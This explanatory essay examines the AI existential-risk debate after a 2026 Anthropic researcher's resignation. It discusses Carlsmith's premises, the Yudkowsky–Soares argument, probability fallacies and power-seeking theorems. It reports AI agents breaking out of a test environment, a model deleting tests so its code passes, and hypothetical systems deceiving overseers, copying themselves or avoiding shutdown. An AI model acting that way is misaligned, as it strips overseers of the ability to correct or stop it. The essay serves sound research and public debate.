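# Is Advanced AI Risk Tractable, and Does Public Alarm Without Practical Action Do Harm?

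## What is in dispute, and what brought it to a head in 2026?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence more capable than today's will harm whole societies or even cause human extinction. Researchers have argued about it for many years, mostly among themselves. Some think people could permanently lose control of such systems, while others think the argument for this depends on too many doubtful steps. The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X.

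### The resignation and the reply from inside Anthropic

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He spent the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) He also claimed that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. NDTV quoted the thread at length, including his prediction of systems that would soon "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He thought that many people at OpenAI had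 not taken in the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but pressed on because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

He addressed his main request to researchers still inside the companies. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Elsewhere in the thread he doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that preventing one might need "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

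Two days later the thread had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for the business magazine Fortune. Earlier resignations over safety had drawn far fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 at 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 at roughly one million in its first 48 hours. The argument had hardly changed since those resignations. Coxon attributed the greater attention to timing, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and politicians of both parties took up the warning within about two days.

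The 150 million views are no reason to trust Coxon over Leike. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an availability cascade from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described how a belief can seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, carried more weight. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Within a day he wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance of this above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and the company was not clearly on track to find one. He also wrote, in a qualification that several early news reports left out, "I think the risk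 from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

So the low figure and the high one do not conflict. The 10 per cent is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. It depends on two further forecasts, that such systems will arrive within ten years and that nobody will have learned to control them by then. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also argues that a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero.

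Hubinger's statement does support the narrower of Coxon's claims, about what the builders believe. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed it. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also said nobody can yet align such models dependably, and that current techniques merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior". But all three researchers chose to work on the danger, so they are not a representative sample of the industry. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies hold similar views and is unsure whether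 they are a majority. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that no outsider can verify the fear that executives are said to express only in private.

### What the critics objected to

Forlini complained that the post was vague, with no proof and nothing specific that the public or regulators could act on. She said Coxon pointed to no project that someone could shut down and shared no emails or screenshots in which company leaders brushed a warning aside. He also proposed no legislation, named no executive who should step down, and offered no better way for Anthropic to develop its models. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, had asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini could find no answer in the thread to pass on.

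Other journalists made related complaints. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that such generalities would raise public anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed no inside information about the practices that troubled him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though its writers also thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

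Krietzberg was right on the facts, and Coxon's own interviews support him. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he had worked for. These remarks seem at odds with the claim that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon explained that he feared what would come next, because he thought a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners, however good its intentions.

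But the evidence Forlini wanted, such as an email in which a manager ignores a safety warning, would be evidence of negligence. It would be useful to a regulator building a case, but it would show very little about whether anyone can control a system far more capable than its makers. Claims about control need other support, such as reasoning about how capable systems would behave and tests of existing systems.

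Forlini's charge that Coxon proposed nothing is somewhat too strong, since his thread did mention a temporary ban. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he also suggested in the WIRED interview that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that wider international agreements might follow. Gonzales notes that there is no broad consensus on where those limits should lie. These are measures for companies and governments, so a reader who didn't work at an AI company still had nothing to do. Other people on social media suggested calling legislators. The fair version of Forlini's criticism is that Coxon named a grave danger and mentioned a remedy in passing, but gave most of his enormous audience no part in it.

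Some critics attacked motives instead. They said Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The charge fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that when Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he answered that one need only look at the chief executives' public statements. Anthropic responded that it builds its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

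Forlini expressly rejected the view that Coxon had done more harm than good. She credited him with giving up the Anthropic stock, and thought that a resignation with little detail might even make it easier for others to speak, since they would not feel obliged to prove their claims. She wrote that "this is an incredibly serious issue" and that the public needs to hear from credible insiders. But she regretted that his warning was not more specific, because a more specific one might already have changed something.

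### What the words mean

Much of the confusion that week came from vocabulary. Today's models already outperform people at some tasks, including mathematics and software, but their abilities are too uneven to come near superintelligence as defined above. Hubinger expects recursive self-improvement to close this gap. An AI system helps to design a successor that is better at AI research, and the successor designs the next one faster or better still. If each round takes less time than the last, people have less time to examine each new system before the next arrives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called racing towards this point risky days before Coxon resigned, and favoured slowing down.

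Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend and do not want. It requires no malice. A programming model told to make software pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests instead. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. As long as an operator can switch a misaligned system off, people can try to repair it. The fear about superintelligence is that a misaligned system could be capable enough to prevent the repair, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other machines.

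An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. If people survived indefinitely under AI systems that they could never overrule, with no say in what became of the world, many researchers would count this as an existential catastrophe even though nobody had died. The word "catastrophe" alone also covers events from which humanity could recover, such as a cyberattack that crippled a country's power grid or an engineered disease that killed millions. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, expects that superintelligence built without more robust alignment would mean permanent loss of control, and adds that "if that happens then most people could die". He presents mass death as a possible consequence of losing control, and even the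 death of most people would not be extinction.

Few participants are as careful. People in the field often ask one another for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but their answers refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly". In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe outcomes. The essay *Varieties of Doom* argues that grouping different outcomes together also confuses different accounts of how the harm would come about. Those differences matter because a remedy for engineered disease may do nothing about a system that resists shutdown.

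Lambert's position is hard to state without these distinctions. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he considers AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating.

### Three questions that come apart

The criticism of Coxon mixed three separate questions: whether the argument for catastrophe is sound, whether people can reduce the risk, and whether a warning without a remedy does harm. The first is about how future AI systems will behave. The second is about tractability, meaning how much the danger would fall for a given amount of effort. The third is about what frightened people do and what laws their representatives then pass.

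People who agree on the first question still disagree on the second. Hubinger accepts the danger and says his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction, also accept it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available. The two positions are compatible, since a halt would allow more time but would not itself align anything. Others may accept the danger and still doubt that the benefits of a halt would outweigh its drawbacks. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this question as separate from whether loss of control deserves to be taken seriously.

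Lambert, by contrast, rejects the extinction argument because he doubts that AI research by AI will speed progress as much as the insiders expect. He is fairly hopeful about the risks he does accept, and thinks each will have its own solutions. He asks for more transparency from the companies and for punishment when their systems break the law. On the third question he is gloomier than Forlini, who takes the danger more seriously but judged the post worth having. Lambert thinks the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem" because it pushed opinion towards the extremes and gave people who want faster development an excuse to dismiss all safety work.

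Whether a warning is true also doesn't determine whether it does harm. An accurate warning could panic a legislature into passing a bad law, as Lorenz feared, while companies might respond to a mistaken one by securing test environments that badly needed it.

The questions are partly connected. If the extinction argument fails completely, there is no extinction risk to reduce, and a halt justified only by that risk would be a waste. If the argument holds and nothing can reduce the risk, it makes little sense to blame Coxon for omitting a remedy that does not exist. But the danger could be real even if Coxon proposed nothing that readers can do, and accepting Hubinger's 10 per cent does not mean accepting that any alarm, however vague, is useful.

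## How does the argument run from premises to catastrophe?

Hubinger and his colleagues told the public how worried they were on X, where they had little room to explain why. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

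The argument starts from the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as power. Money, computing power and freedom from shutdown would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith contrasts the result with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

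### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and those plans accurately account for what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. A chess program is not an APS system, however well it plays, because its plans concern only the game.

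All six premises are about what happens by 2070. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this a 65 per cent probability, based mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers to substitute theirs.

The second premise, to which Carlsmith assigned a probability of 80 per cent, is that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems. Most of the work that companies and governments want from AI seems to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without together forming an APS system.

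The third premise is about alignment, and Carlsmith found it much harder to judge. It says that a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation it met after release, is much harder to build than one that sometimes would but looks good enough to release anyway. One reason to expect this is that developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and they neither choose nor fully understand the objectives the system acquires. On the other hand, developers can train hard against any power-seeking they observe, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. A system would also need quite specific incentives to fake good behaviour, and would have to escape detection by people looking for it. Carlsmith settled on a probability of 40 per cent for the premise.

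The fourth premise is that some of these systems seek power after release and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith put the probability of this premise at 65 per cent. Smaller failures would probably come first and give people a chance to respond, and nobody wants to be responsible for a trillion-dollar mistake. But developers differ greatly in caution, and he expected the less responsible ones to go ahead despite the risk, which would put pressure on the others to follow.

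The fifth premise is that the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave this outcome, which is much worse than a trillion dollars of damage, a probability of 40 per cent. After a frightening failure, companies might recall products and governments might ban whole classes of system. Countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. Carlsmith also described how correction could fail. Automated AI research might leave too little time to correct problems. Safe systems might cost more or perform worse than risky ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk.

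The last premise is that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith thought 95 per cent likely. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

| By 2070 | Probability, if all earlier premises are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
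| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### What the 5 per cent depends on

Each figure in the middle column is a conditional probability, which assumes that every earlier premise is true. The figures can be multiplied because the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Carlsmith's forecast that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, at least by this route, is therefore the running total of 13.5 per cent, not the 65 per cent listed for premise 4.

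Confusing the two kinds of figure changes the result substantially. Suppose someone estimated the chance of trillion-dollar damage without assuming the first three premises, and entered the resulting 13.5 per cent as the fourth figure. The final answer would fall from 5.1 to 1.1 per cent, because the calculation would count the doubts about those premises twice.

Honest disagreement about the premises can also change the result. If premises 3 and 5 rise from 40 to 60 per cent each, with the others unchanged, the total rises from 5.1 to 11.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it reaches 20.6 per cent. Raising the first two premises has less effect. A reader who was certain that people would be able to build APS systems, and would have strong incentives to do so, would still get only 9.9 per cent from Carlsmith's other figures. On this argument, rapid progress in AI therefore makes catastrophe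 likely only if alignment is also hard and people fail to correct what goes wrong.

Carlsmith treated his 5 per cent estimate as rough. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent "depending on my mood". He also worried that the story was one very specific way the future could go, and that most of the people he discussed it with already found it alarming.

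In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new figures there for the separate premises, so raising two of them to 60 per cent is only one way to reach that estimate. His estimate is for humans losing power by 2070, which they might survive, so it is a different forecast from Hubinger's similar figure for human extinction.

### The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

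Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reach a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) makes the book's reasoning easier to compare with Carlsmith's. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper uses the same structure to set out the book's argument that a system would be disastrous. Its sketch, presented as one simplified reading of the book, has the main claim that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, it causes a catastrophe for civilisation. This claim rests on four subclaims, all of which must be true.

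The first subclaim is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. AI has improved as developers added data and computing power, and on this view no barrier will stop the trend before it gets there. The second is that such a system would not be aligned with human survival. Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces, and instrumental convergence leads the system to seek power. Indifference to people, even without hatred, would be enough for it to kill them. The third is that a misaligned superintelligence would escape containment and overpower humanity. The fourth is that the first lethal failure would be final. Humanity could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and the system would hide its misalignment until people had already lost control.

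A claim that begins with "if anyone builds" does not logically depend on the first subclaim, but the warning would not be urgent without it. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects that the book's case for this subclaim presumes, without discussion, that success in areas such as chess and protein structure prediction will carry over to scientific discovery, which has no clear datasets or goals. This objection is weaker now that models outperform people in parts of mathematics. It still has some force, because mathematicians can check a proof, and much of science has no test that clear.

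The larger difference from Carlsmith is in the fourth subclaim. His argument includes a visible disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage, and he gives humanity a 60 per cent chance of stopping things there. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for no usable warning. Soares had already explained why in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, and that developers could pass through that range very quickly if progress is fast. He also doubted that people would use a warning if they got one. Covid-19 cost ten trillion dollars and was a warning about pandemics, yet he predicted that governments would still not ban the riskiest research on viruses.

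In his answers to the comments, Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling. But he pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He also expected developers to spend years working with increasingly capable systems, releasing them in limited settings and withdrawing them when something went wrong. Whether people get that practice is probably the most important difference between the two arguments, because it affects how well they can align a system and recover from a failure.

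Present evidence can settle only part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues list experiments in which AI agents, trained in one setting, pursued a different goal when the setting changed. These support the second subclaim, but the agents were narrow systems, and researchers dispute how far the result applies to language models. The trend linking capability to computing power has held so far but may not continue all the way to superintelligence. Because superintelligence has no predecessors, the evidence has to come largely from theory and analogy, and reviewers can judge the quality of the reasoning but cannot check the answer against experience. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could resolve every serious objection to the book's argument. The same lack of direct evidence also counts against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be safe.

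Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to sign a treaty against building superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that the main claim supports this decision only with two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. The book argues for both "far less fully". A reader could therefore accept all four subclaims and still favour another remedy. For instance, the main claim covers only superintelligence built with current techniques, so it leaves open whether researchers could develop a safer way to train AI. The danger by itself also doesn't show that a treaty would work. A country that stopped development would give up some of the benefits of AI and might fall behind others that refused to sign.

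### Does multiplying the steps mislead?

Both arguments depend on several claims all being true, and people are bad at judging how likely that is. A claim of the form "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone, yet added detail often makes a story more believable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 68 per cent of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and also make a particular cut than to support unwed mothers at all. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

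A story about AI can mislead readers in the same way, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model copies itself out of a laboratory, earns money through fraud, hires people who don't know whom they are working for, has them assemble a dangerous virus, and releases it before anybody notices. A reader who finds each step plausible may think the whole story is plausible too. But if each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before, the probability of the whole story is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Writing down the steps with their probabilities, as Carlsmith did, is a good way to avoid this mistake.

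Yudkowsky thinks this defence causes an error of its own, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of getting through each. When Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance.

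Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that tend to occur together. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

The first mistake, failing to update each probability on the earlier results, is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose that half of all builders are careful and pass each inspection 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and pass only 5 per cent of the time. A client picks a builder at random, and the builder faces six inspections. The chance of passing any one of them is 50 per cent, and multiplying those six chances together gives 1.6 per cent. The true chance of passing all six is about 37 per cent, because half of builders are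 careful and careful builders pass all six 73.5 per cent of the time. A builder who has passed the first inspection is very probably careful, so his chance of passing the second is above 90 per cent.

Soares makes this criticism of Carlsmith, arguing that if AI has caused trillion-dollar damage, people have probably handled it badly for some time, and the same incompetence would make the next step more likely too. Carlsmith partly agreed and had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes. He also noted that some pairs of premises have no common cause. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with when APS systems arrive.

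The objection about moderate probabilities is harder to prove against a particular person. Soares observes that someone who puts roughly 50 per cent on each step will get about 1.6 per cent from six steps and 12.5 per cent from three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between those two, and Soares suspects that the method produced it. Carlsmith had tried to check for this with a shorter version of three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. The closeness of the two answers is less reassuring because he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

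Soares gave the three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. When he went through all six, he got 69 per cent. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, which he took as a sign that he too had committed the fallacy to some degree. But he and Carlsmith are about seventy points apart on the three-premise version. Most of that gap must come from their different beliefs about alignment, the arrival of powerful systems and the competence of governments, and very little from the arithmetic.

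The other complaint is that an estimate can leave out some of the routes to an outcome. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* has an example from Joe Biden's presidency. "Biden is removed from office and Kamala Harris becomes president" cannot be likelier than "Harris becomes president", since she could also run for the office and win. A forecaster who calculated only the chance of the removal route would have put her chances too low. Similarly, if three independent routes to an AI catastrophe each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 minus 0.9 cubed, or about 27 per cent. An argument is called disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a disjunctive argument about the step at which AI overtakes people in science and engineering. Software has several advantages over human brains, such as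 speed and the ability to use more computing power, and the essay argues that any one of them could be enough.

Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity with no strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he doubts that they account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. This seems reasonable for most of his premises, since AI can't disempower humanity unless somebody builds a capable system and that system does a great deal of damage. MIRI's several advantages are also mostly different ways for a single premise to come true, so they would raise that premise's probability without removing the need for the others.

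Some claims do require many things to happen, and multiplying the probabilities is then correct. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that on New Year's Day a person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's many-step estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route worth counting. He wanted to see more cases of the method in use before anyone labelled it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a separate discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, in which someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

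Soares's best point is that the estimate depends on whether catastrophe or survival is assumed to require a chain of conditions. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, and got a 95 per cent chance that things turn out well. But in that version any one of six lucky outcomes is enough to save humanity, so the answer was bound to be high. Soares illustrated the reverse by supposing that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it well. Moderate probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these conditions then give humanity a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

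If catastrophe requires all of Carlsmith's premises, its probability is 5 per cent, and if survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, its probability is 22.5 per cent. That leaves more than 70 per cent for futures with neither catastrophe nor survival. Unless the individual probabilities are badly wrong, at least one list must include a condition that isn't necessary. Carlsmith thought Soares's list did. He answered that people might still manage with less than twenty years, and that a research community that was not especially competent could still solve an easy version of the problem.

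## Which steps do critics reject, and what is the reply?

Carlsmith and Soares gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, but both thought that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power. Some philosophers and AI developers reject that step, or accept only a much weaker version of it. Others doubt that AI will speed up its own development so much that humans can't oversee it. These two objections weaken the argument for catastrophe the most. A system that never sought power over people could still cause accidents, but it wouldn't resist attempts to contain it. If AI progress stayed gradual, people would have longer to learn from early failures, as Carlsmith hoped they would.

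### From useful power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. The weakest, which few people dispute, is that power would help achieve many different goals.

A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would actually pursue power. Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow, using bank robbery as an example. Money would help him achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To predict his behaviour, we need to know what else he values and how much, as well as how useful he would find the money.

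The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim: that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want to earn money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly any try to rule the world. Thorstad doesn't think people hold back only because they would probably fail, since most find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. A system that disempowered humanity would have to care so little about the consequences that it would accept them to gain power.

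An AI system wouldn't have to be hostile to compete with people for resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, so their goals look compatible, but they would conflict if there weren't enough energy for both projects. However, people compete for resources every day without trying to disempower one another forever, so the example supports the claim about pursuing power more than the claim about catastrophe.

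### Why ordinary misalignment may not be enough

The usual way to fill this gap is to say that developers will release misaligned systems and that these systems would have a strong enough motive to seek power. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to overthrow humanity. A catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or valuing something else so strongly that this harm no longer affects the system's decisions.

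Known examples of misalignment are mostly closer to the tea example. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but also learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. When researchers placed it where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to continue and developers to miss some of them. But he points out that many examples involve very simple systems. A language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is pointless.

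Thorstad makes the same reply to a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so it can test drugs on them. He put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best. It produced a refusal, which stated that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

That exchange is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a system that knew what people would want but didn't care could give the same answer. Thorstad grants that a system planning to disempower people wouldn't announce it. The exchange does count against an old version of the worry, in which a machine causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), calls the mistake behind this worry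 the "wise fool problem". Theorists imagine a system wise enough to defeat humanity, then model it as too crude to grasp the reasons against doing so.

A system could grasp those reasons without being moved by them, as some people do. Thorstad accepts that this is possible, but he objects that writers assume it without arguing for it. He adds that ordinary moral imperfection wouldn't be enough to make a system want to disempower people, since he is morally imperfect himself and has no wish to disempower anyone.

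### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a mathematical proof. The best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A reward function lists the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They ask what optimal policies usually do when nobody has specified the agent's reward function.

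A cut-down version of their example needs only three final states:

```
Start
 ├── shut down ──> Off
 └── stay on ────> choose A or B
```

The agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, and only the reward there counts. Suppose the three states, Off, A and B, are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order. Off is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best to shut down in those two and to stay on in the other four. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one case out of a hundred.

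The general theorem compares two actions. If the futures available after one include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, the first action is optimal in at least as many rearrangements of any reward function. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single future, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including ones unrelated to the usual score, it is optimal to avoid immediate death.

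Their definition of power also starts from these futures. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and the average covers many possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward Off happens to carry. The choice between A and B has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

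Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, but they disagree about what it implies for real AI systems. Thorstad raises three objections. One is that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which falls short of disempowering humanity. Power in this sense just means being well placed to pursue one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they "do not yet formally understand" when seeking power tends to disempower other agents.

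Another objection uses a thought experiment that Thorstad calls Dreamland. Developers replace the single Off state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, Dreamland offers more futures than the rest of the world, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction were sound, developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. But it is surely wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and wouldn't care how many there were. Counting futures is therefore a poor way to predict behaviour, and the prediction about shutdown relies on it.

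The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad asks the reader to suppose that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most possible rearrangements would make him a criminal. He still did not narrowly escape a life of crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Developers don't assign values at random either. They choose training data and rewards with some care, and the theorem leaves those choices out. Thorstad concluded in 2024 that such results show at most that designers should use some judgement.

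Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, now shares part of this view. He writes on his website, turntrout, that the paper made a serious mistake by assuming that a trained agent tries to get reward. Reward changes a system during training, and the resulting system may pursue a different goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

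Later theorems avoid some of these problems. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and showed that the same tendency appears in many kinds of decision-maker, including ones that settle for a good enough plan, provided that their goals can be changed by adjusting a setting. Turner thinks this result, unlike the first, might apply to realistic training. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied a case closer to trained systems. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), they considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

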